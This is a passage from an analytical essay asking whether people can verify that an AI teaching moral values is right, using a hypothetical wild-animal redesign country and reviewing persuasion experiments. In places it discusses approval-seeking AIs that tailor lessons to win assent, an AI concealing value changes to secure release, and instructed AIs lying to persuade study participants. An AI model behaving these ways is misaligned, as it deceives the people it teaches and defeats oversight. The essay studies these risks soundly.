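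Defenders of progress can reply that some changes would count as improvements by other people's standards as well as ours. An enslaved woman in 1800 didn't need our values to know that she would be better off free. The decline of duelling had no beneficiary quite like her. So we can separate changes that benefited badly treated people by their own standards from changes that merely brought everyone closer to our views. We still have to weigh her gain against other people's losses, since the slaveholder lost something he valued, and many white people who owned no slaves valued the social order for its own sake. The test is harder to apply to animals, because we can't ask them what they want.

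Taylor's account gives a better reply, because it starts from what the losing side already believed. Slaveholders relied on claims about the people they enslaved that were false by the slaveholders' own standards of evidence. That would still be true if we all came to approve of slavery tomorrow. Some of Branwen's examples also look different on this account. If people stopped making offerings to a god because they found that there wasn't one, they corrected a factual error and treated nobody unjustly. It is less clear that people found out anything when they stopped caring about the wishes of the dead.

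These standards also don't always favour the present, so applying them isn't just a way of approving the latest views. Someone who admires abolition for exposing a bias that served the powerful can ask which of our own beliefs serve us, and may well start with our beliefs about the chickens we eat. They may even conclude that people treat animals worse now than in 1800.

### When the AI writes the story

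A capable AI can give people a convincing account of the error its lesson corrected. An honestly mistaken AI will already have one, because it believes it has corrected an error and has thought about why people made it. An approval-seeking AI can try out several accounts and keep the one people like best. By the thirtieth year, the 85% all know the AI's story of how people used to look at nature.

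Suppose the AI's story convinces readers 95% of the time if the change was progress and 85% if it was drift. A convincing story then raises the probability of progress only from 0.5 to 0.53. The country would do better to follow Taylor and also have someone write the story of the opposite change, in which people who favoured redesign come to see that they were wrong. Suppose a skilled writer who believes this story convinces readers 30% of the time if the change was progress and 70% if it was drift. If a change passes only when the AI's story is convincing and the opposite story isn't, and the two results are independent, progress passes 66.5% of the time and drift 25.5%. A pass then raises the probability of progress from 0.5 to 0.72.

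But if the AI writes both stories, it may write the opposite one badly, either on purpose or because it can't see its appeal. If that story convinces only 30% of readers regardless of whether the change was progress or drift, a pass again raises the probability to 0.53, so the second story adds nothing.

The country can also check the AI's story against what people used to think. If the AI teaches that people opposed redesign because they believed in the balance of nature, the first-year records will show that this was true of some opponents and false of others. An approval-seeking AI that has read the records can write a second story that fits the other opponents. But while those opponents are alive, somebody can read it to them and ask whether they ever thought that.

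## Certifying the teacher instead of the lesson

Patients rely on someone having examined their doctor instead of checking every prescription themselves. Before its schools open, a country could likewise establish that its governing AI reasons well about morality, and then accept what the AI teaches. The AI wouldn't yet have taught the examiners, so the country wouldn't have to look for judges unexposed to its teaching thirty years later. The examiners also wouldn't have to agree about redesigning ecosystems.

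### The case for trusting a better judge

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends a view of this kind. Bentham's Bulldog is the pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, an ethics blogger who wrote the essay while visiting the research organisation Forethought. He argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, provided the AIs reflect on moral questions and revise their values when they meet good arguments. His essay is about decision-making, but most of his reasons also apply to teaching.

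He thinks developers could make AIs far more virtuous than people, because evolution shaped people without any moral aim. He also expects AIs to be cleverer, and fast enough to keep up with a world that AI is changing quickly. Every past society made terrible moral mistakes, so ours is probably making some now. One of his examples is wild-animal suffering. He says most people have never thought about it, and he expects that most wouldn't care even if a superintelligence told them it mattered a great deal. So an AI that only gave advice would leave the worst errors in place, because people resist correcting those most. He compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

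On this view, the AI only has to be better than the alternative. Human values will change over the centuries anyway, and he expects that without careful reflection, the values that spread most easily will dominate. People could prevent this only by locking in their current values, which would have been a disaster in any past society. He concludes that drift is no special objection to putting reflective AIs in charge.

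That is a fair reply to someone who wants values to stay as they are, but it doesn't help a country find out whether its AI has taught it something true. The country also can't say that the AI makes fewer moral mistakes than human teachers without knowing some of the right answers to moral questions. We know Carlsen is better than a beginner because he wins, but moral teachers have no comparable record of wins and losses.

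Bentham's Bulldog considers how people could tell whether a value is objectively right or merely one the AI likes. He would ask the AI, once people have good evidence that it is a skilled philosopher. His proposal therefore depends heavily on how they get that evidence.

### Six conditions

He lists six conditions that an AI should meet before people hand over most critical decisions.

| Condition | What people should look for |
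|---|---|
| Alignment | Friendly behaviour even when the AI has a chance to misbehave, or research into its internal workings that reveals its motives |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, some views that people don't hold, and good marks from professional philosophers |
| No lock-in | Willingness to change its values, and no wish to make the present ones permanent |
| Coherence | Steady preferences that change only for good reasons |
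| Intelligence | Enough ability for the decisions it will make, and a huge advantage over people before it makes most of them |
| A record | Good decisions at lower stakes, such as running a company, followed by a period of advising people on bigger ones |

An honestly mistaken AI could meet all six. It has no hidden motive to find. It can reach a mistaken view that no human holds as easily as it can reach an original insight. It can listen with an open mind to a holdout's case for the wolves and still find the case weak, because the AI gives too little weight to a wolf's way of life.

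The alignment condition is more useful against an approval-seeking AI. Researchers who studied its internal workings might find that it predicts which lesson people will like before it decides what to teach. They would learn less from its behaviour, which may be pleasant whether or not anyone is watching. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to find out fairly soon after advanced AI arrives whether they have solved alignment, partly because a misaligned superintelligence might well kill them. But people might not notice that an AI is wrong about wolves, because the error would leave them alive and quite possibly content.

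Judging an AI by its coherence might even favour a mistaken one. An AI that counts only suffering can rank a hundred forests without contradicting itself. One that also cares about wildness has to weigh the two against each other and will probably be less consistent, even if wildness does matter. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the sequel to his essay, Bentham's Bulldog admits that reflection may make an AI's beliefs consistent but leave them wrong if its starting point was wrong.

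He also proposes some safeguards. Governments could require AIs from several companies to agree on a plan, though this, like using several teachers, helps only if the AIs make different mistakes. If people hand over power early, he wants a legal process for taking it back. The wild-animal country could keep such a process in its constitution for thirty years, but people who went to the AI's schools would see little reason to use it.

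### What a good record shows

Suppose the AI runs the country's water company for ten years before it takes over the schools. It forecasts demand accurately and keeps its promises to customers. When it finds lead in a reservoir, it tells them the same day, although this costs the company a lot of money. This record is evidence about its ethics as well as its competence, since an AI that hid the lead would be a poor choice to teach children right from wrong.

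The record covers honesty and care for people's health, on which nearly everyone already agrees. Two AIs could agree about all that, disagree over whether a wolf's way of life matters apart from how the wolf feels, and still run the water company identically. A longer record wouldn't settle the matter. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that people can grade a forecaster's short-range predictions before trusting the long-range ones, but never get that kind of feedback in ethics. Opinion can settle on a view without people knowing whether it is right.

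How much an examination helps depends heavily on whether it catches AIs that are good at everything except new moral questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all candidate AIs are sound moral reasoners, and that 90% of what the sound ones teach on new moral questions is right, compared with 40% for the others. If 90% of sound AIs and 60% of unsound ones pass, a pass raises the probability that an AI is sound from 0.5 to 0.6, and the probability that a given new lesson is right from 0.65 to 0.70. If only 10% of unsound AIs passed, a pass would raise the probability that the lesson is right to 0.85.

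Relying on a certificate also makes every lesson depend on a single judgment. A country that tests each lesson may wrongly accept one bad lesson and still reject the next. If it instead certifies an unsound AI and stops checking, it accepts every mistake the AI makes.

### Checking answers that nobody can verify

In the sequel, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Part of his case is that humans already know things they can't verify, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution selected for a general ability to reason, not for knowledge like this, and philosophical ability came with it. The same might happen with AI, but he isn't sure it will, and he describes two ways to improve the odds.

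One is an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, whether or not they like the conclusions. Developers use the grades to build a better philosopher, which grades the next AI, and so on. The plan relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write, as many readers of Derek Parfit can. It also relies on this staying true at every step. If each sound AI has a 95% chance of choosing a sound successor, and an unsound one never does, the chance that the AI is still sound after ten steps is about 60%. According to Forethought's notes on an interview with Bentham's Bulldog, the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that AIs can grade each other as well as the plan requires. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that the best Kantian may reason no worse than the best utilitarian, in which case both would get top marks even though they might well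 disagree about wolves.

He prefers a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligences that follow different rules of reasoning. Some might trust intuitions more, for example, and others might more strongly prefer simple theories. The developers would see which rules do best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physics and forecasting, and then put moral questions to the AIs that follow those rules.

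This would weed out a lot of bad reasoning. But physicists made progress partly by learning to distrust intuitions, such as the one that a moving cannonball needs something to keep pushing it, so rules that dismiss intuitions might win the contest. An AI that followed those rules would ignore the feeling that something is lost when wolves stop hunting, which may be the best evidence anyone has on that question. The contest also can't distinguish two sets of rules that differ only in how they treat moral intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right moral view may require the right starting intuitions, but he hopes superintelligences will at least lack common human biases, such as caring too little about the size of a problem.

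The country could also test AIs on past moral errors. Developers might train an AI only on texts from before 1700 and see whether it concludes that nobody may own a person. An AI that did so would have found an error that most of its sources shared, which is closer to a moral teacher's work than running a water company is. But the examiners could only ask about errors people have since discovered, and a developer who guessed the questions could prepare the AI for them.

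### Superhuman at chemistry, poor at ethics

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, doubts that AI will become good at philosophy just by improving at other things. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai 2019) and the discussion below it argue that developers can push AI much harder in science because experiments show when it has gone wrong, while philosophy has no equivalent check. Companies also have more to gain from technical ability, so they may neglect philosophical ability. One of the two technical remedies Dai finds most promising is to solve "metaphilosophy", which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning. He asks how, without that understanding, we would know whether an AI was helping us with philosophy or pushing us "off the rails".

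Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that AIs would probably have much the same mix of abilities as people, because developers were producing them in a similar way. He also noted that AIs can learn from all the philosophy on the internet, and that a cooperative AI could help people work on metaphilosophy. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself philosophy, so an AI that was bad at philosophy would be little help with it. He agreed that AIs might pick up philosophical ability the way humans did, but nobody knows how that happened, and he thought it risky to count on it happening again. Shah called that a strong argument.

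AI has improved a great deal since 2019. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates, though not as well as doctoral students. That makes it harder to believe that AIs will stay hopeless at philosophy, but Dai's question remains open, because a model can learn to write answers that impress evaluators who share all its mistakes.

Dai's later post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* illustrates this with image generators, which used to draw hands with six fingers. Anyone could see the mistake, so developers knew when they had fixed it, and the hands have since become much better. Few people can spot a bad philosophical argument so quickly. A commenter objected that people would easily notice if an AI was a poor philosopher and wouldn't hand power to it, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at maths.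 Dai replied that he was quite uncertain, and that his uncertainty left a lot of room for risk. The commenter is probably right about an AI that often contradicts itself. The country should worry more about one that argues better than its examiners and makes a mistake that none of them notices.

Carlsmith expects a superintelligence to know how people would extend their moral ideas to new cases. He thinks it will be harder to make sure that it actually reasons that way. He also thinks there may be no single correct way to do moral philosophy. If so, the examiners could certify only that an AI is sound by somebody's standards. The obvious choice is the standards of the first year's citizens, but they disagreed about redesigning ecosystems, which only 15% of them wanted to do.

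### Would the AI have taught it anyway?

Examiners who can't check a conclusion can still look into where it came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody slipped you a pill to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species does grow wild there), but you have lost your reason for holding it. Philosophers call this kind of argument a debunking argument.

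Sharon Street applied the idea to human values in her 2006 paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Natural selection favoured people who loved their children and returned favours, because they left more descendants. If moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, selection would have favoured those people whatever the truths were. Our values would then match the truths only by luck, unless evolution favoured ancestors who could detect moral truth. Street thinks an ability to detect moral truth is a poor explanation of our values, because we can explain why parents love their children without it. She concludes that moral truths depend on our attitudes, so it would be unsurprising if we knew some of them.

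Bentham's Bulldog takes the same fact, that evolution never selected anyone for philosophical knowledge, as a reason for optimism about AI. He may be right that reasoning can outgrow its origins. But an AI gets its values from human writing and from training that rewards some answers over others. If that process would have led it to favour redesign whether or not redesign was right, then its sincere belief is worth no more than the belief about baobabs. Dale and Saad point out that an AI could reach this conclusion about itself, since it would know that people had shaped its values and that people often influence each other's values by methods that have little to do with truth.

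An approval-seeking AI clearly fails this test, because it would have taught whatever won people's assent. The honest AI is harder to judge, partly because both sides can use debunking arguments. Holdouts can say that people pity fawns because evolution made us respond to large eyes and helpless babies, while supporters can say that people love wild landscapes because our ancestors found food in them. Dale and Saad mention two philosophers, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who use such arguments against selfishness but think that universal benevolence survives them. A supporter of redesign would welcome that result, but a holdout would ask why the same arguments don't also undermine benevolence.

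### Truths that could not have been otherwise

To ask whether the AI would have taught redesign even if it had been wrong, we have to imagine that it was wrong. We can do this for some of the claims behind it. If voles felt no pain, there would be less reason to protect them from owls, and we can ask whether the AI would have noticed. But the case for redesign also depends on basic moral principles, perhaps that suffering matters equally whoever feels it. Many philosophers think that basic moral truths, if there are any, are like the truths of arithmetic and could not have been different. If they are right and the principle is true, there is no possible situation in which it is false. On the usual theory of such sentences, "had it been false, the AI would still have taught it" and "had it been false, the AI would not have taught it" are then both automatically true, so neither tells us anything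 about the AI.

We can avoid the problem by using probabilities that reflect our own uncertainty. 8,633 is 89 times 97, so it could not have been prime, but someone who doesn't know this can still say that a good calculator will almost certainly call it prime if it is and almost certainly won't if it isn't. We need only probabilities like these to judge how well a test discriminates. But we trust the calculator because it has been right about other numbers, and the AI has no such record on disputed moral principles.

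The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane has suggested asking whether we could easily have been wrong. If the truth couldn't have been different, we could easily have been wrong only if we could easily have believed something else. The country could test this by training its AI twenty times, with the material in a different order and different people rating the answers. If only eleven of the twenty AIs favour redesign, the schools' AI probably holds its view by accident, which would be a serious warning. If all twenty favour it, the view isn't an accident, but that would be only mildly reassuring, because a pill that reliably instilled the view would also work on all twenty.

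Daniel Korman and Dustin Locke instead argue that people should give up a moral belief if they think it neither explains nor is explained by any moral facts. This standard may be too strict, because it isn't clear that basic moral truths explain anybody's beliefs, including the holdouts'. A weaker version is easier to use. If the AI says it favours redesign because of animals' pain, examiners can show it a fawn and an eel with equal evidence of pain. If it cares much more about the fawn, its view probably comes more from its human raters' fondness for fawns than from the animals' pain.

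Katia Vavova points out that we have to take a lot for granted to debunk anything. If we set aside all our moral beliefs, we have no idea what the moral truth is, so we have no reason to think that evolution led us away from it. The same goes for an AI's training. The examiners should therefore set aside only the disputed moral beliefs and judge the AI on moral questions where supporters and holdouts agree. This is fair to both sides, but success on those questions is weaker evidence that the AI is right about a disputed question the more that question differs from them.

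If Street is right that moral truths depend on attitudes, redesign would have been wrong if people's attitudes had differed in the relevant ways. It therefore makes sense again to ask whether the AI would then have taught something else. The examiners would have to start from the attitudes people had before the schools opened, because the AI has been changing them ever since. Dale and Saad add that Street's view doesn't protect every value from debunking, since people who reflected with full information might drop a value after learning how it evolved.

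### How long a certificate lasts

The condition against lock-in means that the country certifies an AI with one set of values and then expects it to change them. Dale and Saad describe several ways this could go wrong. An AI might pass every test and first meet a debunking argument after it is in use. It might meet the argument during training, change its values, and hide the change because revealing it would stop its release. Or it might respond sensibly to each argument but end up with terrible values after a long series of them, especially if it chose which arguments to look for. They recommend erring toward AIs that change their values too little rather than too much, because one bad change could make a safe AI dangerous, while a good change wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. An AI built this way might also be slower to correct the large moral errors that Bentham's Bulldog wants it to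 find.

The country could examine the AI again every few years, but more and more of the examiners would have been taught by it. The country could also keep an unaltered copy of the AI it certified in the first year, and ask the copy whether each later change of view followed from good reasons. The copy could catch later errors, but it would be unlikely to object to one it had held from the start.

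## Whether people are more easily persuaded of what is true

If examiners can't establish that the AI is right about morality, the country has to rely on its citizens to judge the lessons. It already does this when it trusts a view more because people adopted it after weighing arguments or kept it after hearing objections. Both tests assume that good arguments persuade people more often than bad ones. If they don't, people will accept a mistaken argument as readily as a sound one and dismiss a decisive objection as readily as a weak one.

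A persuader has a *truth advantage* to the extent that they are more persuasive when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. If a teacher has no truth advantage, a pupil's agreement is no evidence that the lesson is right, however carefully the pupil thought about it.

### Weapons that work better for one side

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander distinguishes symmetric from asymmetric weapons. Violence is symmetric because being right doesn't make anyone better at fighting, and rhetoric and storytelling are symmetric because a good writer can use them for any cause. Logical debate is asymmetric because people who are right have an easier time proving it. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* quotes his warning that this holds in ideal conditions, which may never occur in real life.

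In a later essay, which Play Podcasts carries, Alexander argues that without asymmetric weapons, any sustained moral progress would be a coincidence. Even a slight advantage for the truth could improve a society over the centuries. Suppose the right side wins 55% of moral disputes, and the disputes are independent. After 100 of them, there is about an 82% chance that the society has settled more questions rightly than wrongly, compared with 46% if every dispute were a coin toss. But learning which side won a single dispute raises the probability that it was right only from 0.5 to 0.55, which would hardly help a country that wants to know whether it is right about wolves.

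Alexander also worries that on some issues people may be more easily persuaded of what is false. He takes this from *The Secret of Our Success*, Joseph Henrich's book about customs that work even though nobody can explain why. In one example, Amazonian families spend days scraping, washing and boiling bitter cassava. A sceptic could point out that boiling alone removes the bitter taste, and that nobody who tried it fell ill that week. The sceptic would probably win the debate, and the cyanide left in the cassava would slowly poison the village. The holdouts in the wild-animal country may be in a similar position, if a wolf's way of life matters for reasons they can't yet put into words.

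### Four experiments with known answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured the truth advantage on questions that have correct answers. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They also said how confident they were. Then they discussed five questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the advisor, usually an AI, which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

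In the first four conversations, the AI built a track record by always arguing for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

The table gives the percentage who switched to the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

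| Fifth question | Did they find out the answers? | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they were sure about, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they were sure about, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

The results for unsure participants come from two experiments with 123 and 128 students. The other results come from a third experiment, in which about 200 students talked to the AI. In its fifth conversation, the AI always argued for a wrong answer, and the students had been 95% confident on average in the right one. Chance could easily explain the gap between 38% and 48%.

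So people learned whether to trust the AI only if someone told them the answers. Even then, that trust could mislead them. Among students who had found out that the AI was right four times in a row, 67% let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. If the governing AI's forecasts about rivers and harvests keep coming true, people may likewise believe it more readily when it is wrong about what they owe to wolves.

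Students who never found out the answers were still more easily persuaded of true ones. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, 81% came round to true answers and 48% to false ones. But those who had resisted the false answers were no more suspicious of the AI in the fifth conversation. When students found out that the AI had been wrong every time, they rated honest error and instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations, although it had been instructed to mislead them. Citizens who caught their AI teacher in several mistakes might likewise be unable to tell whether it was honestly mistaken or seeking approval.

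### Who gets the truth advantage

Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with someone and its track record did not indicate whether it was right in that case. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Most of that difference came from people who were confident at the start.

| Confidence at the start | AI persuades someone who is wrong | AI persuades someone who is right |
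|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

These figures are estimates from a statistical model. They imply that learning the AI had changed a confident person's mind would raise the probability that the AI was right from 0.5 to 0.56, while learning it had changed an unsure person's mind would barely affect that probability.

Confidence alone didn't make people right, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A more likely explanation is that people who were confident and right often knew something that helped them find the flaw in a bad argument. Someone with no settled view has less to check the AI against. If moral lessons work the same way, the truth advantage will be smallest among children, the people a governing AI teaches most.

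The results give some support to the test of reasons. In the third experiment, some students got a one-line message naming an answer instead of a discussion. Those who never found out the answers switched to 25% of the true answers and 32% of the false ones, so the truth had no advantage. It seems to have had one only when people could question the AI. This fits the idea that discussion exposes errors, although discussion also made the AI much better at persuading people of false answers.

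As in the debates between AI models, the advantage may belong to claims the persuader believes rather than to true ones. In a fourth experiment, some of the advisors were people. When they had to argue against their own answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the answer they argued for was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the rates were 56% and 43% respectively, a gap that chance could explain. People seem to have been mainly bad at defending falsehoods they didn't believe.

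The same may be true of AI. Jones and colleagues point out that the true answer was generally also the one the AI would have given if simply asked. The truth's advantage might therefore have come from the AI arguing for what it was already inclined to say. The AI also abandoned its position in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood, but only once in 1,467 conversations in which it defended the truth. When the researchers left out those conversations, the truth's overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance. An AI that sincerely believes redesign is right would presumably abandon its position less often.

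Some of what persuaded people had little to do with the truth. Flattery in the AI's opening message predicted persuasion better than anything else the researchers looked for, but they didn't assign flattery at random, so they can't be sure it was the cause. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade, while people who claimed expertise in the subject were not. People who are hard to persuade aren't necessarily good at telling truth from falsehood, because someone who never changes their mind also resists every correction.

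### Checking claims instead of counting converts

The same conversations contained a much better clue. When the AI argued for a false answer, it made false statements in 94% of conversations. When it argued for a true one, it did so in 7%. Suppose someone could check every statement and passed only conversations without a false one. True answers would then pass 93% of the time and false ones 6%, so a pass would raise the probability that the AI was right from 0.5 to about 0.94. (Another AI did the checking here, and it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other.)

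The wild-animal country should therefore have an independent person check the AI's claims about animals and forests. If the AI teaches that few voles live long enough to breed, an ecologist can measure how many do. This would catch an AI that defends redesign with invented facts.

Like debate, this approach wouldn't catch an AI whose only mistake is to give suffering too much weight. The gap between 94% and 7% comes from questions on which a false conclusion usually needs a false statement to support it, but a false moral conclusion may need only a false moral premise.

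### From billiard balls to ethics

None of the questions in these experiments was about right and wrong, so applying the results to ethics is an inference. Jones and colleagues say it's unclear how well their results would apply to subjects where people hold strong views tied to their identity, such as politics and ethics. They didn't pay participants for correct answers, and they measured beliefs immediately after each conversation. Three of the four experiments used students at one American university.

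The main reason to expect truth to be less of an advantage in persuading people about ethics is the lack of feedback that Carlsmith pointed out. A person who gives up eating meat doesn't soon find out whether they were right.

Ethics does get some feedback, though. People who suffer under a moral mistake often say so, and some of them run away or revolt. A forecast behind a moral view can also prove wrong, as it would if redesigned forests contained more hungry animals. The feedback is weakest when those affected can't speak and the disagreement isn't about facts, as in the dispute about wolves.

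People may also be more stubborn about morality than about billiard balls. Someone who has hunted with her father since she was ten probably won't give up her view of wildness after a five-minute chat. Her stubbornness slows the AI down whether or not the AI is right. It favors the truth only if people hold correct moral views more firmly than mistaken ones, and we have no good way to measure that.

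### Good reasons, no reasons and fortune-telling squirrels

Experiments on moral advice can at least show whether people respond to the quality of an argument. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies with 189, 490 and 663 people in Britain. The studies used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell your uncle an old laptop for $200 after finding that you could get $300 online. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one.

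In the first study, people read four sentences of advice that the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read unselfish advice. The attribution made no detectable difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second study, people first asked an AI about problems of their own choosing. It gave some of them sensible advice, but the researchers had told it to give others useless advice. For example, it advised one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. People who got useless advice rated it 71 points lower on average than those who got sensible advice. But when the AI then gave ordinary advice about one of the dilemmas, Landes and colleagues found no evidence that its earlier performance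 affected how much this advice swayed people.

The third study gave everyone selfish advice but varied the reasons for it. The advice came with good reasons, with absurd reasons, such as that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price, or with no reasons, only a neutral restatement of the dilemma. Advice without reasons made answers about 7 points more selfish. The reported averages imply a shift of about 10 points with good reasons, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Absurd reasons made answers about 7 points less selfish. Landes and colleagues treat that reversal cautiously because they hadn't predicted it when they registered the study.

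They conclude that people follow AI advice if it seems good enough. People reject obvious nonsense, but beyond that, better reasons don't persuade them much more. This would protect the wild-animal country from an AI that recommended redesign because of squirrels, but not from a capable AI that was honestly mistaken and gave respectable-looking reasons.

I'm not sure the study shows quite that much. The "good reasons" for selling the laptop online were mostly things people already knew, such as that an extra $100 is useful. The version without reasons mentioned both prices, so people could easily work out the main argument themselves. A new and surprising argument might do better. The study was also too small to reliably detect a 3-point difference, so good reasons may have a slight advantage that it missed.

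Still, a larger experiment points the same way. In *Justification optional* (2026), apparently the published version of *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave 1,269 people advice on a dilemma about sacrificing someone. Reasons made no detectable difference there either, even when people thought the advice came from a human moral advisor, so the weakness of reasons isn't limited to advice from machines.

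Moral advice sometimes works better in one direction. In a dissertation on AI moral advice, Wolff found that advice to respect moral rules reliably changed people's choices in moral dilemmas, while advice to produce the best overall outcome hardly changed them. A believer in moral rules could take this as evidence that true moral advice is more persuasive, but a utilitarian could attribute it to a prejudice that good arguments have yet to overcome. The experiment can't show who is right, because both explanations predict the same result.

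### A chatbot that argued for more and for less

Teng and colleagues built a chatbot to shift moral ratings, and it moved them in both directions. This might seem to show that people are no more easily persuaded of true moral claims than of false ones.

But the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which was close to average opinion. A separate group had rated the eight acts between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 9, on average. If average opinion is roughly right about managers who promote their relatives, the chatbot moved nearly everyone closer to the truth. To test whether it could teach errors equally well, the researchers would also have needed it to push some people away from the middle.

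Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean, the drift of extreme ratings back towards the middle, by comparing the acts people had discussed with acts they had rated similarly but hadn't discussed. Immediately after the conversations, only ratings of the discussed acts had changed. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings of undiscussed acts also fell, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression. So the evidence that the chatbot changed people's ratings is better than the evidence that the whole effect lasted. The study was also small. Only 47 of the 53 participants, young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong, answered the follow-up, and the analysis of stricter ratings used only 26.

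The chatbot had a weaker and less consistent effect on how much punishment people thought each act deserved, which leaves some doubt about how deeply their values had changed. The claim that people were unaware of the influence is also uncertain. The only evidence for it is how much they liked each chatbot and how convincing they found it, and someone can notice a chatbot's influence and still like it.

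### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The most encouraging evidence comes from people many would have expected to be impossible to persuade. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had an AI discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed them. According to Landes and colleagues' summary, belief fell by 20% on average, and the reduction hadn't changed significantly two months later.

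This matters for the wild-animal country because it suggests that a conversation can be enough to make people give up a mistaken view they have held for years. If citizens have drifted, a patient critic with good evidence might bring some of them back.

This result doesn't yet show a truth advantage. To measure one, we would also need to know how much an equally capable AI could raise belief in the same theories among people who started out equally sure the theories were false. If belief rose by 20%, the experiment would have shown only that AI is persuasive. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that the AI arguing for the theories would do somewhat worse with people who hold firm, correct views, and about equally well with people who have no firm view.

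Conspiracy theories are also about facts, so someone who thinks the moon landings were faked can look at the evidence the AI offers. Political opinions mix facts with values, and the shifts in them are modest. Jones and colleagues say a shift of about 10 percentage points is typical of comparable studies, including Hackenburg and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). As with opinions on facial recognition, a shift of that size needn't mean that anyone's values changed.

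### Thirty years of lessons

Even the longest conversations and follow-ups in these studies were far shorter than a childhood. Jones and colleagues' participants had five short conversations in one session, and Teng and colleagues followed up after two weeks. Over thirty years, people might get used to the AI's tricks, the effect of each lesson might fade before the next, or small effects might add up.

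If the effects of repeated lessons add up, they can shrink a truth advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nobody favours redesign at first, and that each year the AI's lessons convince 10% of those who don't yet favour it if redesign is right, and 5% if it is wrong. After the first year, twice as many people will favour redesign if it is right as if it is wrong. If nobody ever changes their mind back, 96% will favour it after thirty years if it is right, and 79% if it is wrong. The ratio will have fallen from 2 to about 1.2, because the AI will have had time to convince most people in either case.

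The result is different if critics also win back some of the converts each year, say 5% if redesign is right and 10% if it is wrong. Support then settles at about 67% if redesign is right and 33% if it is wrong, and this two-to-one advantage lasts as long as the critics keep working. A country that wants to benefit from people's ability to recognise good arguments therefore has to keep both sides arguing throughout the thirty years. A single debate at the end would come after most people had made up their minds.

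No experiment of this kind, however long, could measure a truth advantage in ethics without an agreed list of correct answers. Researchers could use moral questions that now seem settled, but their results might depend on whom they tested. They would surely find it easier to persuade people today that slavery is wrong than that it is right. With white Virginians in 1800, they might well have found the opposite and reported a truth advantage for the claim that slavery is right.

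Anyone who thinks the right values are those people would reach after ideal reflection could use another test. Researchers could ask people about redesign after one conversation with the AI, and again after a year of hearing the best of both sides. If the conversation usually moved people towards the view they held a year later, it would have the relevant kind of advantage, and researchers could show this without knowing the moral facts. But, as with the shepherd's year of reflection, the result might depend on which side people heard first.

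## Whether any test survives a superhumanly persuasive teacher

Even if a country keeps both sides arguing, its citizens still have to tell good arguments from bad ones. This is hard even when the people arguing are about as clever as their audience. A governing AI might argue far better than any of its critics and know what each listener is likely to accept, so a mistaken lesson could pass any test that depends on convincing someone.

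### How persuasive AI is now

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

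The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something non-political.

| Persuader | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

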